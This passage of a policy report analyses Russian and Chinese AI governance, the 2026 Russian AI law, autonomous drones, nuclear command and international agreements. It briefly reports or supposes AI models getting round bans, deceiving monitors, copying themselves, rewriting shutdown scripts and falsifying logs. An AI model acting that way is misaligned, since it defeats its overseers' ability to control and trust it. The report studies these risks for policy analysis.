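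Russia's isolation makes this worse. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands, and the company has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, because of sanctions and because foreign customers don't want Russian agencies to have access to their data. So a successful Russian developer must either settle for a fairly small domestic market or leave the country.

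Kiselev goes too far in claiming that countries where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. China's ruling party also controls the courts, yet Chinese models are only months behind the leading ones. China, however, has a vast market, many competing private developers and far more chips than Russia. Weak institutions probably do much more damage in a country that lacks these advantages.

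The main counterargument is that sanctions helped Russian AI by removing its competitors. Huxiu argues this, noting that local products filled the gap within about two years. Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users and is among the ten most popular mobile AI apps worldwide. GigaChat 4 also supports the argument, since Sber might not have paid for its own model if it could have relied on an American one.

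Russia has popular AI products, but some are built on foreign technology. Yandex has a large audience for an assistant that started from Alibaba's weights. Russian policy encouraged such borrowing. From 2016 the state favoured software on an official register of Russian products, but it let companies use any amount of foreign open-source code, so they could qualify without inventing much. The AI law of 2026 likewise allows foreign open components in models that it calls "national", though not in "sovereign" ones. Some insiders remain worried despite the growth of local products. Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, warned in September that Russia could fall "catastrophically" behind despite having the skills to build its own AI, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026), in *В «Яндексе» спрогнозировали катастрофическое отставание России в искусственном интеллекте*.

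### Running models that Russia did not build

Russia is unlikely to build a frontier model in the next few years. It would need many times more chips than it can smuggle, and smuggling is getting harder. It would also need to replace researchers who have left and have little reason to return. A more efficient training method could help, but developers with more chips could use it too.

Running a model is much easier than training one. Sber's example set-up for GigaChat 4 is two servers with eight H100s each. A single Delta Sprut XL filled with H200s would have more than twice as much memory. A few dozen smuggled servers are too few to train a frontier model, but they could run a dozen or more copies of a large open-weight one.

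Capability is the first of the four conditions for losing control, and Russia is therefore only about as far behind on it as the best model it can download. GigaChat's weaknesses hardly matter to a Russian organisation that wants the strongest available agent. Chinese open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American models in 2026, and a Russian ministry could have one running within days of its release. MTS's customers were already using Moonshot's Kimi models before Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network.

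Like others who copy models, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS know less than the original developer about how their models fail. If Qwen had a hidden tendency to deceive its monitors, all three companies' models could have inherited it, and further training in Russian wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Russia's access also depends on the Chinese government. If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, Russia could keep those it had already downloaded, but its capability would then grow only as fast as Sber could improve GigaChat or someone could steal a better model.

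## What Russian leaders and law say about controlling AI

When Russian leaders talk about controlling AI, they usually mean that Russians rather than foreigners should control it. Since 2023 Vladimir Putin has spoken mostly about dependence on Western technology and about foreign models that shape what Russians think. He has said little about systems that escape the people running them, though he came close to the subject in November 2026. The AI law he signed in July 2026 requires some developers to show that their models respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", but it doesn't appear to require any of them to test whether a model could evade its operators.

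### Putin's statements since 2023

Putin gives his main speech on AI each year as a guest of Sber, a leading Russian developer, at its AI Journey conference in Moscow. In 2024 he toured a GigaChat stand there with Sber's chief executive, German Gref (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024).

| When | Where | Dangers discussed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Journey | A Western monopoly on AI, and Western systems that ignore or cancel Russian language and culture |
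| February 2024 | Interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson | Uncontrolled development of AI |
| November 2025 | AI Journey | "Critical dependence" on foreign systems, and language models that can influence whole nations |
| December 2025 | Presidential human rights council | State secrets leaking through officials' use of Western models |
| November 2026 | AI Journey | Foreigners who could switch off Russia's technology, foreign values, cyberattacks, and models that try to get round bans |

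Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) covered the first of these speeches. Bryanski's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (2025) and Sokolov covered the November 2025 speech, in which Putin called AI a matter of "state, technological, and value-based sovereignty".

The Carlson interview is the main exception before 2026. Putin said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped the use of gunpowder. But he said that countries would need an international agreement once they recognised the uncontrolled development of AI as a threat. He mentioned genetics in the same answer and did not describe how AI might get out of control.

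In December 2025, Igor Ashmanov, an IT entrepreneur who campaigns for state control of the internet, warned Putin that officials who used Western models for their daily work would leak secrets. Putin replied that the spread of AI was irreversible but needed strict human control. This exchange is harder to classify. Sokolov takes "human" to mean the state, which is probably right because Ashmanov had asked about foreign spying.

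### The speech of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Putin said that people should define the steps AI agents may not take without human control and participation. He added that models were becoming smarter and more cunning, and were even trying to get round certain bans, according to state broadcaster Vesti's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026). This is the closest he has come to describing loss of control, and the behaviour he described resembles some of what China's standards committee, TC260, listed two months earlier.

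However, Kommersant's *Путин: нужно разработать правовые нормы для ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that Putin was discussing agents used in business, which already sign contracts and make payments. He wanted liability insurance for both the developer and the service that uses the agent, to cover the agent's errors. Insurance suits mistakes common enough for an insurer to price, such as a payment to the wrong account, but it would do much less about a rare disaster that nobody could afford to compensate.

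Limits on what agents may do could still reduce the risk of losing control. If a bank required a person to approve every payment an agent made, an agent trying to rent computers for copies of itself would have to steal someone's credentials or find machines it could use for free.

Putin asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the industry's AI alliance to agree on the rules and propose them to the government. Sber, a bank that also develops AI agents, would therefore help write the limits on its own products. It knows more about those products than most officials do, but it has a commercial reason to keep the limits loose.

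Elsewhere in the speech, Putin said that AI could multiply people's mistakes and ill intentions as well as their abilities. He said specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Vesti's *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ* (2026). Most of this is about misuse, but he also warned that AI's access to data, systems and resources could create further threats. That warning would apply equally to an agent that nobody had told to do harm.

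Sovereignty took up more of the speech. Vedomosti reports that Putin said Russia must not return to a situation in which somebody presses a button and everything stops working. China's ambassador to the United Nations had asked in 2023 for a button that people could press to stop AI, whereas Putin was worried about a button in foreign hands. Vesti published at least nine items on the speech, and only one was mainly about limits on agents. The others covered subjects such as foreign values, electricity shortages and the danger of excessive bans. Counting headlines is a crude measure, but it gives much the same ranking of topics as the earlier speeches.

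### What the 2026 law covers

Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, has only 13 articles. An earlier draft would have regulated the whole AI market. According to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's summary, *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), legislators narrowed the draft to large foundation models and removed the provisions on "trusted" models and liability. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) describes the result as a shift from controlling the market to supporting major Russian developers.

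The law defines a large foundation model as one that has at least a billion parameters, can do many different tasks at about a human level or better, and serves as a basis for other software. The size threshold is low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. The Russian law has no separate category for the most capable models, while the European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. GigaChat 4 took roughly half that for the first stage of its training, so even one of Russia's strongest models might not count as especially dangerous under European rules.

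Developers can apply for one of two kinds of official status, which may bring state support:

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Data and processing | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Official check | Russian law and traditional values | The same |
| Origin | A Russian company develops it at every stage | Foreign components allowed under an open licence |
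| Other condition | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | A Russian company sets and modifies the model's essential characteristics |

Yandex's Alice AI started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so it could qualify as national but not as sovereign. Even that depends on which characteristics the government decides are essential.

The sovereign category might improve safety by accident, because a developer that can repeat the whole training process has data and records that someone copying a model lacks, and investigators could use them to find out why a model misbehaved. For national models, the law deals with who controls a foreign component and whether its licence is open, but a component could meet both conditions and still contain a hidden fault.

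The requirement to use Russian data centres would let Russian officials physically switch off a dangerous model, and it would make agencies less likely to unknowingly send passwords to a foreign company. But the agencies would lose the foreign provider's monitoring and its ability to cut off access.

### What developers have to do

From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical measures to keep their models secure, set rules for operating them, and document them well enough for others to judge whether they are safe to use. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026), an entry in a database of technology laws, classifies the security duty as cybersecurity regulation. The Russian word *bezopasnost*, like the Chinese *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so regulators could read the duty more broadly.

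Summaries of the law by Pepeliaev Group and two other law firms mention no test for dangerous capabilities and no power to halt a dangerous model. The government could add both in later regulations, which will contain most of the detail. According to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the authorities had not yet set penalties for breaking the law, and a draft resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator.

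That ministry has been much more specific about what models may say. The Atlantic Council reports that Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister there, said in April 2026 that AI should have mechanisms to censor both users' questions and the model's answers. Such a filter could also block some requests for attack code, but it would be much less useful against an agent that gives acceptable answers and then disables its own monitoring.

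The law also leaves a large gap, because its security duties apply only to models with one of the two statuses and it doesn't ban others, including foreign ones. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) says the government may reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, probably starting with state information systems. But systems already using another model on 1 March 2027 are exempt from that restriction until 1 September 2032 if they keep and process their data in Russia. A ministry already running an unmodified DeepSeek model on 1 March 2027 could keep using it for five and a half years, and no one would have to meet the security duties for it.

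Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian security software company InfoWatch, accused the bill of "fundamentally ignoring security issues", bne IntelliNews reports. She also said it failed to protect people against autonomous machine decisions that affect their rights, and would entrench Sber and Yandex as a monopoly. InfoWatch would profit from stricter rules, but the lawyers' more neutral summaries support her claim that the bill lacks serious safety requirements.

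### The AI headquarters

Putin ordered a central AI headquarters in November 2025, and the next month Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced a proposal to set it up. Sokolov describes its job as directing, enforcing and monitoring the use of generative AI in every industry and region. The government had already created an office in 2023 to check that officials carried out instructions on AI, and it was unclear what would happen to that office.

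On 10 April 2026 Putin announced a committee to shape AI strategy and coordinate the work, according to *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence* (2026). In November he proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036, Izvestia (2026) reports. The committee may be another form of the same project.

A strong central body could help in an emergency, because it could give orders to several ministries at once. But if Putin judges its leaders by how quickly AI spreads, they will have little reason to look for dangerous behaviour, and a halt would count against them. The known descriptions of the body's job don't include investigating incidents.

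### Developers and researchers

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, has compared countries with their own AI to a nuclear club. *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*, a summary of an interview, says he counted Russia among seven such countries and wanted at least two or three original Russian models for sensitive public services. The comparison is about the power that membership brings, and the summary mentions no AI equivalent of the accidents, inspections and arms-control treaties that nuclear weapons led to.

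Gref said during the 2026 conference that the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis, according to a Vedomosti headline. The remark doesn't show what he thinks about runaway AI.

Russian AI safety research mostly grew out of information security. In 2024 several institutions, including the Academy of Cryptography and the Institute for System Programming in Moscow, formed a consortium to study AI security. Researchers in this field, which Russians often call trusted AI, try to stop attackers from poisoning training data, exploiting flaws in the software that developers build on, or altering inputs to make a model produce errors.

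Some of these skills would help against loss of control, because an institute that can find a back door planted in a Qwen model is more likely to notice other hidden behaviour in it. But searching for an enemy's sabotage is different from testing whether an untampered model deceives its operators. Russia has no well-known counterpart to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for deception and self-copying, though a cryptography academy may well keep some of its work secret, so unpublished tests are possible.

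### How Russian statements compare with Chinese ones

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Xi called for measures against loss of control, July 2026 | Putin called for limits on agents, November 2026 |
| Technical guidance | Three versions of a framework, the latest with a nine-page appendix on agents | Nothing comparable is known |
| Rules for agents | Official guidelines, May 2026 | Industry asked to propose rules, November 2026 |
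| Most dramatic warning | The party journal Qiushi, on human survival | Patriarch Kirill, on the apocalypse |
| Binding national test for escape | None | None |

The patriarch, who heads the Russian Orthodox Church, saw AI development as a sign of the approaching apocalypse, according to an RBC (2026) headline from the day of Putin's speech. His warning does not appear to be based on technical evidence.

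Xi and Putin differ less on controlling AI than the people below them do. Each leader said only a few sentences about it, four months apart. In China, a standards committee had already described models that rewrite shutdown scripts, and prominent scientists had been warning about extinction for years. A Russian engineer who wanted to act on Putin's remark would have much less official material to work from. Neither country has turned its leader's words into a binding test.

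### Indifference or the lack of a frontier model

One explanation for Russia's near silence is that its leaders don't care about controlling AI. This fits the law, which legislators weakened on safety as they revised it, and Putin's repeated warnings against excessive bans. It fits the November speech less well, because a leader who didn't care would probably not have mentioned models that get round restrictions.

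The other explanation is that Russia has no frontier model. Eric Xu of Huawei argued about China that developers who have never seen a model evade a shutdown have less reason to write about it. But China's ambassador asked for a stop button in July 2023, ten months before any Chinese model passed GPT-4, so Chinese officials spoke up even though their country's models were a year or more behind. They may have expected China to have frontier models soon, which Russian officials can't expect of Russia.

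Sber also can't easily use this excuse, because Vedyakhin claimed that its GigaChat Ultra Preview was on a par with ChatGPT 5.0. If Sber believes that, it should be testing for the same dangers as American developers. And Russian organisations can run Chinese models much stronger than their own.

A better explanation is that officials are preoccupied with dangers they have already experienced. Foreign companies have cut Russia off from chips and services since 2022, so officials are familiar with the risk that foreigners could shut off technology Russia depends on. AI agents that disobey instructions are still mostly a problem in other countries. One serious incident in a Russian bank or ministry could quickly change officials' priorities. A Russian institute could start testing for deception and self-copying without waiting for an incident or a new law, because Sber has published GigaChat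 4's weights and the Shanghai laboratory has described its tests.

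## AI in Chinese and Russian weapons and nuclear command

Russia probably already uses a drone in Ukraine that picks its own targets and can't be recalled. China's armed forces are buying AI while their own experts publish doubts about whether officers can trust it. There is no public evidence that either country lets AI decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. For now, both are more likely to lose control of a simple weapon that makes a mistake too fast for people to correct than of an AI that pursues its own goals. But both have begun adapting general-purpose models for military work, which could lead to systems that pose both risks.

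### How armed forces lose control

Even accurate targeting software will often misidentify targets where civilians greatly outnumber soldiers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone searches a district with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones. Its software recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. It picks out 19 real targets and 49 false ones, so 72% of its targets are civilian. An operator who checked each target and rejected four in five of the false ones would cut them to about ten.

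That check works only if the operator is willing to overrule the machine. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot.

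People can also lose control when every system works as designed. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Two automated military forces could react to each other in the same way, but nobody could pause both or cancel a strike.

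All three failures count as loss of control if commanders can't stop the system in time. However, a drone that hits a bus has no aim beyond finding targets. It can't copy itself or deceive anyone, and it stops being a danger when its battery runs out. A general-purpose model pursuing an unwanted goal, by contrast, could keep looking for ways around the people trying to stop it. If commanders know that a weapon often kills civilians and keep using it, the deaths result from their decision, not from a loss of control.

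The two dangers would combine if an army let a general-purpose model plan operations, choose targets or pass on orders. The model would then have military power without needing to escape. If it falsified its logs, as some models did in the Chinese shutdown tests, its commander would not know what it had done.

A model might also give dangerous advice without any hidden goal. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This is weak evidence of what models would do in a war, because they may be more reckless in a game than with real weapons. It better supports the narrower conclusion that officers should not treat a model's advice as neutral.

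### Russian drones in Ukraine

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers by watching its video feed, so a jammer that breaks the radio link will usually make the drone miss. Russian engineers have responded by using software to do more of the pilot's work. Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv, cites a Russian defence industry source who told the state news agency TASS in August 2025 that all new models in the combat zone could lock on to a target and guide themselves to it "without operator participation". The source may have exaggerated by saying "all" to promote the drones, but the technique is simple and Ukraine uses it too.

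*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communications parts an operator would need to control them, but found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and make decisions. In combat, the drones flew through jammed areas, selected targets and coordinated in groups with the help of visual markings.

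| Step | Remote-controlled drone | Drone with target locking | V2U, according to CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mission | People | People | People |
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Choosing the target | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Calling off the attack | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works | Nobody |

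Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but the missing radio is still hard to explain if a pilot was controlling the drone. It is harder to tell from the wreckage how well the software distinguishes a military lorry from a civilian one. CSIS reports that V2Us have caused civilian casualties and that Russia has continued to develop and use them, so its commanders seem to have accepted the errors.

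Russia also makes heavy use of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. These drones show that war does not always push armies towards autonomy, since a pilot steers them with a clear picture and can break off the attack until the last moment. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but Russian forces adopted it because it worked. They seem to want drones that hit their targets despite jamming, and to care little whether a person or a program steers them.

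Losing skilled pilots to enemy attacks also gives an army a strong reason to want drones that need fewer of them. Sokolov describes a Russian unit called Rubicon that traces control signals to find and kill Ukrainian drone operators.

A draft Russian strategy calls for producing about 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, for civilian and military use, according to CSIS. The small drones that cause most of the deaths are far more numerous. Putin said in April 2025 that the army had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. These figures don't show how many of the drones can choose a target.

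The number of autonomous drones Russia can build depends partly on foreign electronics. Sokolov reports that the V2U drone uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots and similar devices. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and American companies accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. These are cheap consumer-grade parts, so they are easier to smuggle than the data-centre chips that Russia lacks.

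CSIS reports that Russian developers also adapt open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. In April 2025 Putin told the commission that oversees the arms industry to prioritize putting domestic, "protected" AI into automated command systems. Russia is more likely to lose control of a general-purpose model in a command system than in a drone, because software in a headquarters can influence many weapons at once.

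### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system that would let Russia retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. It entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of how it works comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, and from historians who interviewed people like him. They describe five steps:

1. In a crisis, national leaders activate the system.
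2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether its links to the leadership and the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

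Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but by these accounts the leadership rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty. Russia keeps the system's current design secret, so outsiders can't be certain that people still make the final decision.

None of the five steps needs AI in the modern sense. As described, the system follows fixed rules, so engineers can work out in advance how it will respond to each combination of signals. A program that learns from examples would be a poor substitute because there is no data from a real nuclear war to train it on.

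Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate doesn't have to launch on the first warning, which may be false. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The opposing worry is that a cyberattack or a fault in shared equipment could imitate explosions and lost communications at the same time, leaving the officers in the bunker with false information and no one to ask.

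Sokolov reports that Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 includes AI for strategic nuclear forces, air defence and command systems, and he fears that Russia will experiment with AI in nuclear command. But "strategic nuclear forces" could also cover maintenance or guarding bases. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean, is the better-founded concern. A person would presumably decide to launch it, but radio signals travel badly under water, so it would have to navigate by itself for days and might be very hard to recall.

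### What China's armed forces want from AI

China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps at every level from sensors to command. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to combine data from many sensors, recommend decisions faster than an enemy can respond, and coordinate groups of unmanned aircraft and vessels. It also wants AI advisers because they might make up for its commanders' inexperience. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Party leaders and military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or cope with surprises.

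The PLA buys much of this technology from ordinary companies. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Toner heads, studied nearly 350 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts covered autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance, and many were with private firms.

More recent examples involve general-purpose models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in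 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

These cases show interest more than ability. ChatBIT's developers had only about 100,000 military dialogue records to train it on, a tiny amount for a language model. A tender is a request for a product and doesn't prove that any unit received a working one. The Xi'an system's speed matters only if its assessments are right, and an army can't readily check more than 200 of them a second.

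*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers doubted that the PLA had enough good data, reliable sensors or secure networks. They worried that an enemy could deceive an AI system, that commanders could not understand its reasoning, and that its mistakes could escalate a conflict. The PLA's newspaper has argued that AI should assist commanders and carry out their plans, not replace them.

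Engineers may overstate obstacles to get funding for removing them, and published articles don't show what classified programmes have achieved. It still matters that people inside the system can say in print that military AI is unreliable. But their doubts may have little effect if they are junior to the officers who want results.

One test of the PLA's caution will be how many machines it puts under one person's supervision. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones. If 200 drones each needed permission to attack within the same minute, the soldier would have 0.3 seconds for each decision, and so would be involved in every one without time to judge whether to refuse.

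### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Russia opposes new international rules on autonomous weapons more consistently than China does. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records three relevant votes on 1 December 2025, none of them on a binding treaty:

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
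| Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Human control of AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Did not oppose |

The United States voted against all three. It had supported a similar resolution on military AI a year earlier, but now objected that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). Russia explained its opposition in a 2023 debate by saying that a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons undermined work under the existing Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (United Nations, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023).

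Members of that convention decide by consensus, so Russia can block proposals there, while in New York it can only vote against them. In September 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). When they met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said the states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and had dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence (quoted in Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

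About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which Russia, the United States and Israel opposed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia's claim to prefer the convention as a forum is hard to take at face value, because Russia has also used the convention's procedures to weaken the result. Russia is more willing to support international governance of civilian AI. Kommersant reports that a UN committee that same month adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance, which excludes military uses, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions.

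China says it supports a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapon. In 2018 it told the convention's members that a lethal autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- It operates without human intervention throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

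China repeated these criteria in 2022 for the weapons it considers unacceptable. A ban based on them would cover so little that the V2U would remain legal. CSIS describes the drone as lethal, autonomous once launched, and impossible to recall. But it searches for particular kinds of target instead of killing at random, and nothing suggests that it expands its own abilities in flight.

Few generals would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on it. China also said in 2018 that it wanted to prohibit only the use of such weapons, not their development. Even if China favors a narrow ban because it is the only kind that the military powers might accept, it could have shown that it wanted more by voting for the 2025 resolution, which required no one to give up a weapon.

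### The American and Chinese understandings of 2024 and 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest commitment so far when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their summaries of the meeting, both governments said that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was new for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a declaration by about 60 countries, at a summit in Seoul, that included similar language on nuclear weapons.

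The commitment is political, not legally binding, and covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse satellite warnings, estimate whether an attack was real and recommend a response, leaving the president a few minutes to agree or refuse. The US Defense Department says China is preparing to adopt a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. Under that policy, AI's role would matter more because leaders would rely more on the warning and have less time to question it.

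The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and much vaguer. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that people should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes and, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

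The first of those versions would require a person to be involved each time a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a person to order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose all of their targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The Shenzhen announcement also has weaker support from the Chinese side than the one in Lima. The Reuters report published by AsiaOne quotes no Chinese official confirming it. Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi had urged safeguards and human control of AI at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Xi's support for the general idea doesn't confirm any particular promise about weapons. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing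 binding rules on autonomous weapons.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | Both governments, in written summaries | The US Treasury secretary, on television |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decision, or only major operations |
| Legally binding | No | No sign of it |
| Agreed way to check | None | None |

Both promises would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether a person or a program decides to launch. No nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command software, because the inspector might find a way to disable it. Each side could instead show the other a physical step, such as two officers turning keys in a switch that no computer can operate. That would be good evidence about the switch, but it couldn't rule out a hidden way to bypass it.

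Battlefield drones are easier to check once a war has begun, as the V2U shows. An enemy that recovers a drone with no radio knows that no operator could have called off the attack. The enemy learns much less if the drone has a radio, since the pilot may never have used it. In peacetime there is no wreckage to examine, so the United States and China would have to rely on exchanges of military rules, notice of large autonomous exercises and talks after accidents. The emergency channel the two governments have discussed could help with those talks.

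Russia has made no comparable public commitment. Under its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons, which implies a human decision, but the doctrine includes no promise about AI. Russia voted against the 2025 resolution on nuclear command, but so did the United States, Britain and France, which had publicly committed themselves to human control in 2022, so its vote is not strong evidence that it opposes such control. Russia could settle the question with a short public statement but has chosen not to, perhaps partly because a statement would invite questions about Perimeter.

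### Whether war or party control does more to determine caution

Wartime pressure has shaped conventional weapons more clearly than political systems have. Russia and Ukraine are governed very differently, but jamming has driven both to put automatic target tracking on drones. Russia's political system probably affects how many civilian deaths its commanders will tolerate more than whether they want the technology. China has a larger industry and better access to chips than Russia, but it is not at war, so its experts still have time to debate reliability.

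The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and the party's control over it could encourage or discourage the use of autonomous systems. Political officers share authority with commanders so that no unit acts independently, and a party that doesn't trust its commanders to act alone has good reason to distrust autonomous systems. But a leadership that doubts its officers' loyalty or competence might prefer software that obeys headquarters. Xi's removal of many senior officers since 2023, including the head of the force that operates most of China's nuclear missiles, shows that the leadership has such doubts.

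Political control probably matters more in nuclear command. Russia has been at war since 2022, but nobody has shown that it has handed nuclear decisions to a machine. Putin and Xi both have a strong personal interest in keeping those decisions for themselves, and battlefield jamming gives them no reason to delegate them. Only a fear of losing their missiles in a surprise attack would create similar pressure to automate.

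China's caution about AI in conventional weapons is therefore less likely to last than its caution about AI in nuclear ones. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam each other's signals across a wide stretch of sea, where fibre-optic drones would be of little use and fewer civilians would be at risk. Chinese commanders would have much the same reasons as Russian ones to let drones choose their own targets, and probably very little time to consult the party first.
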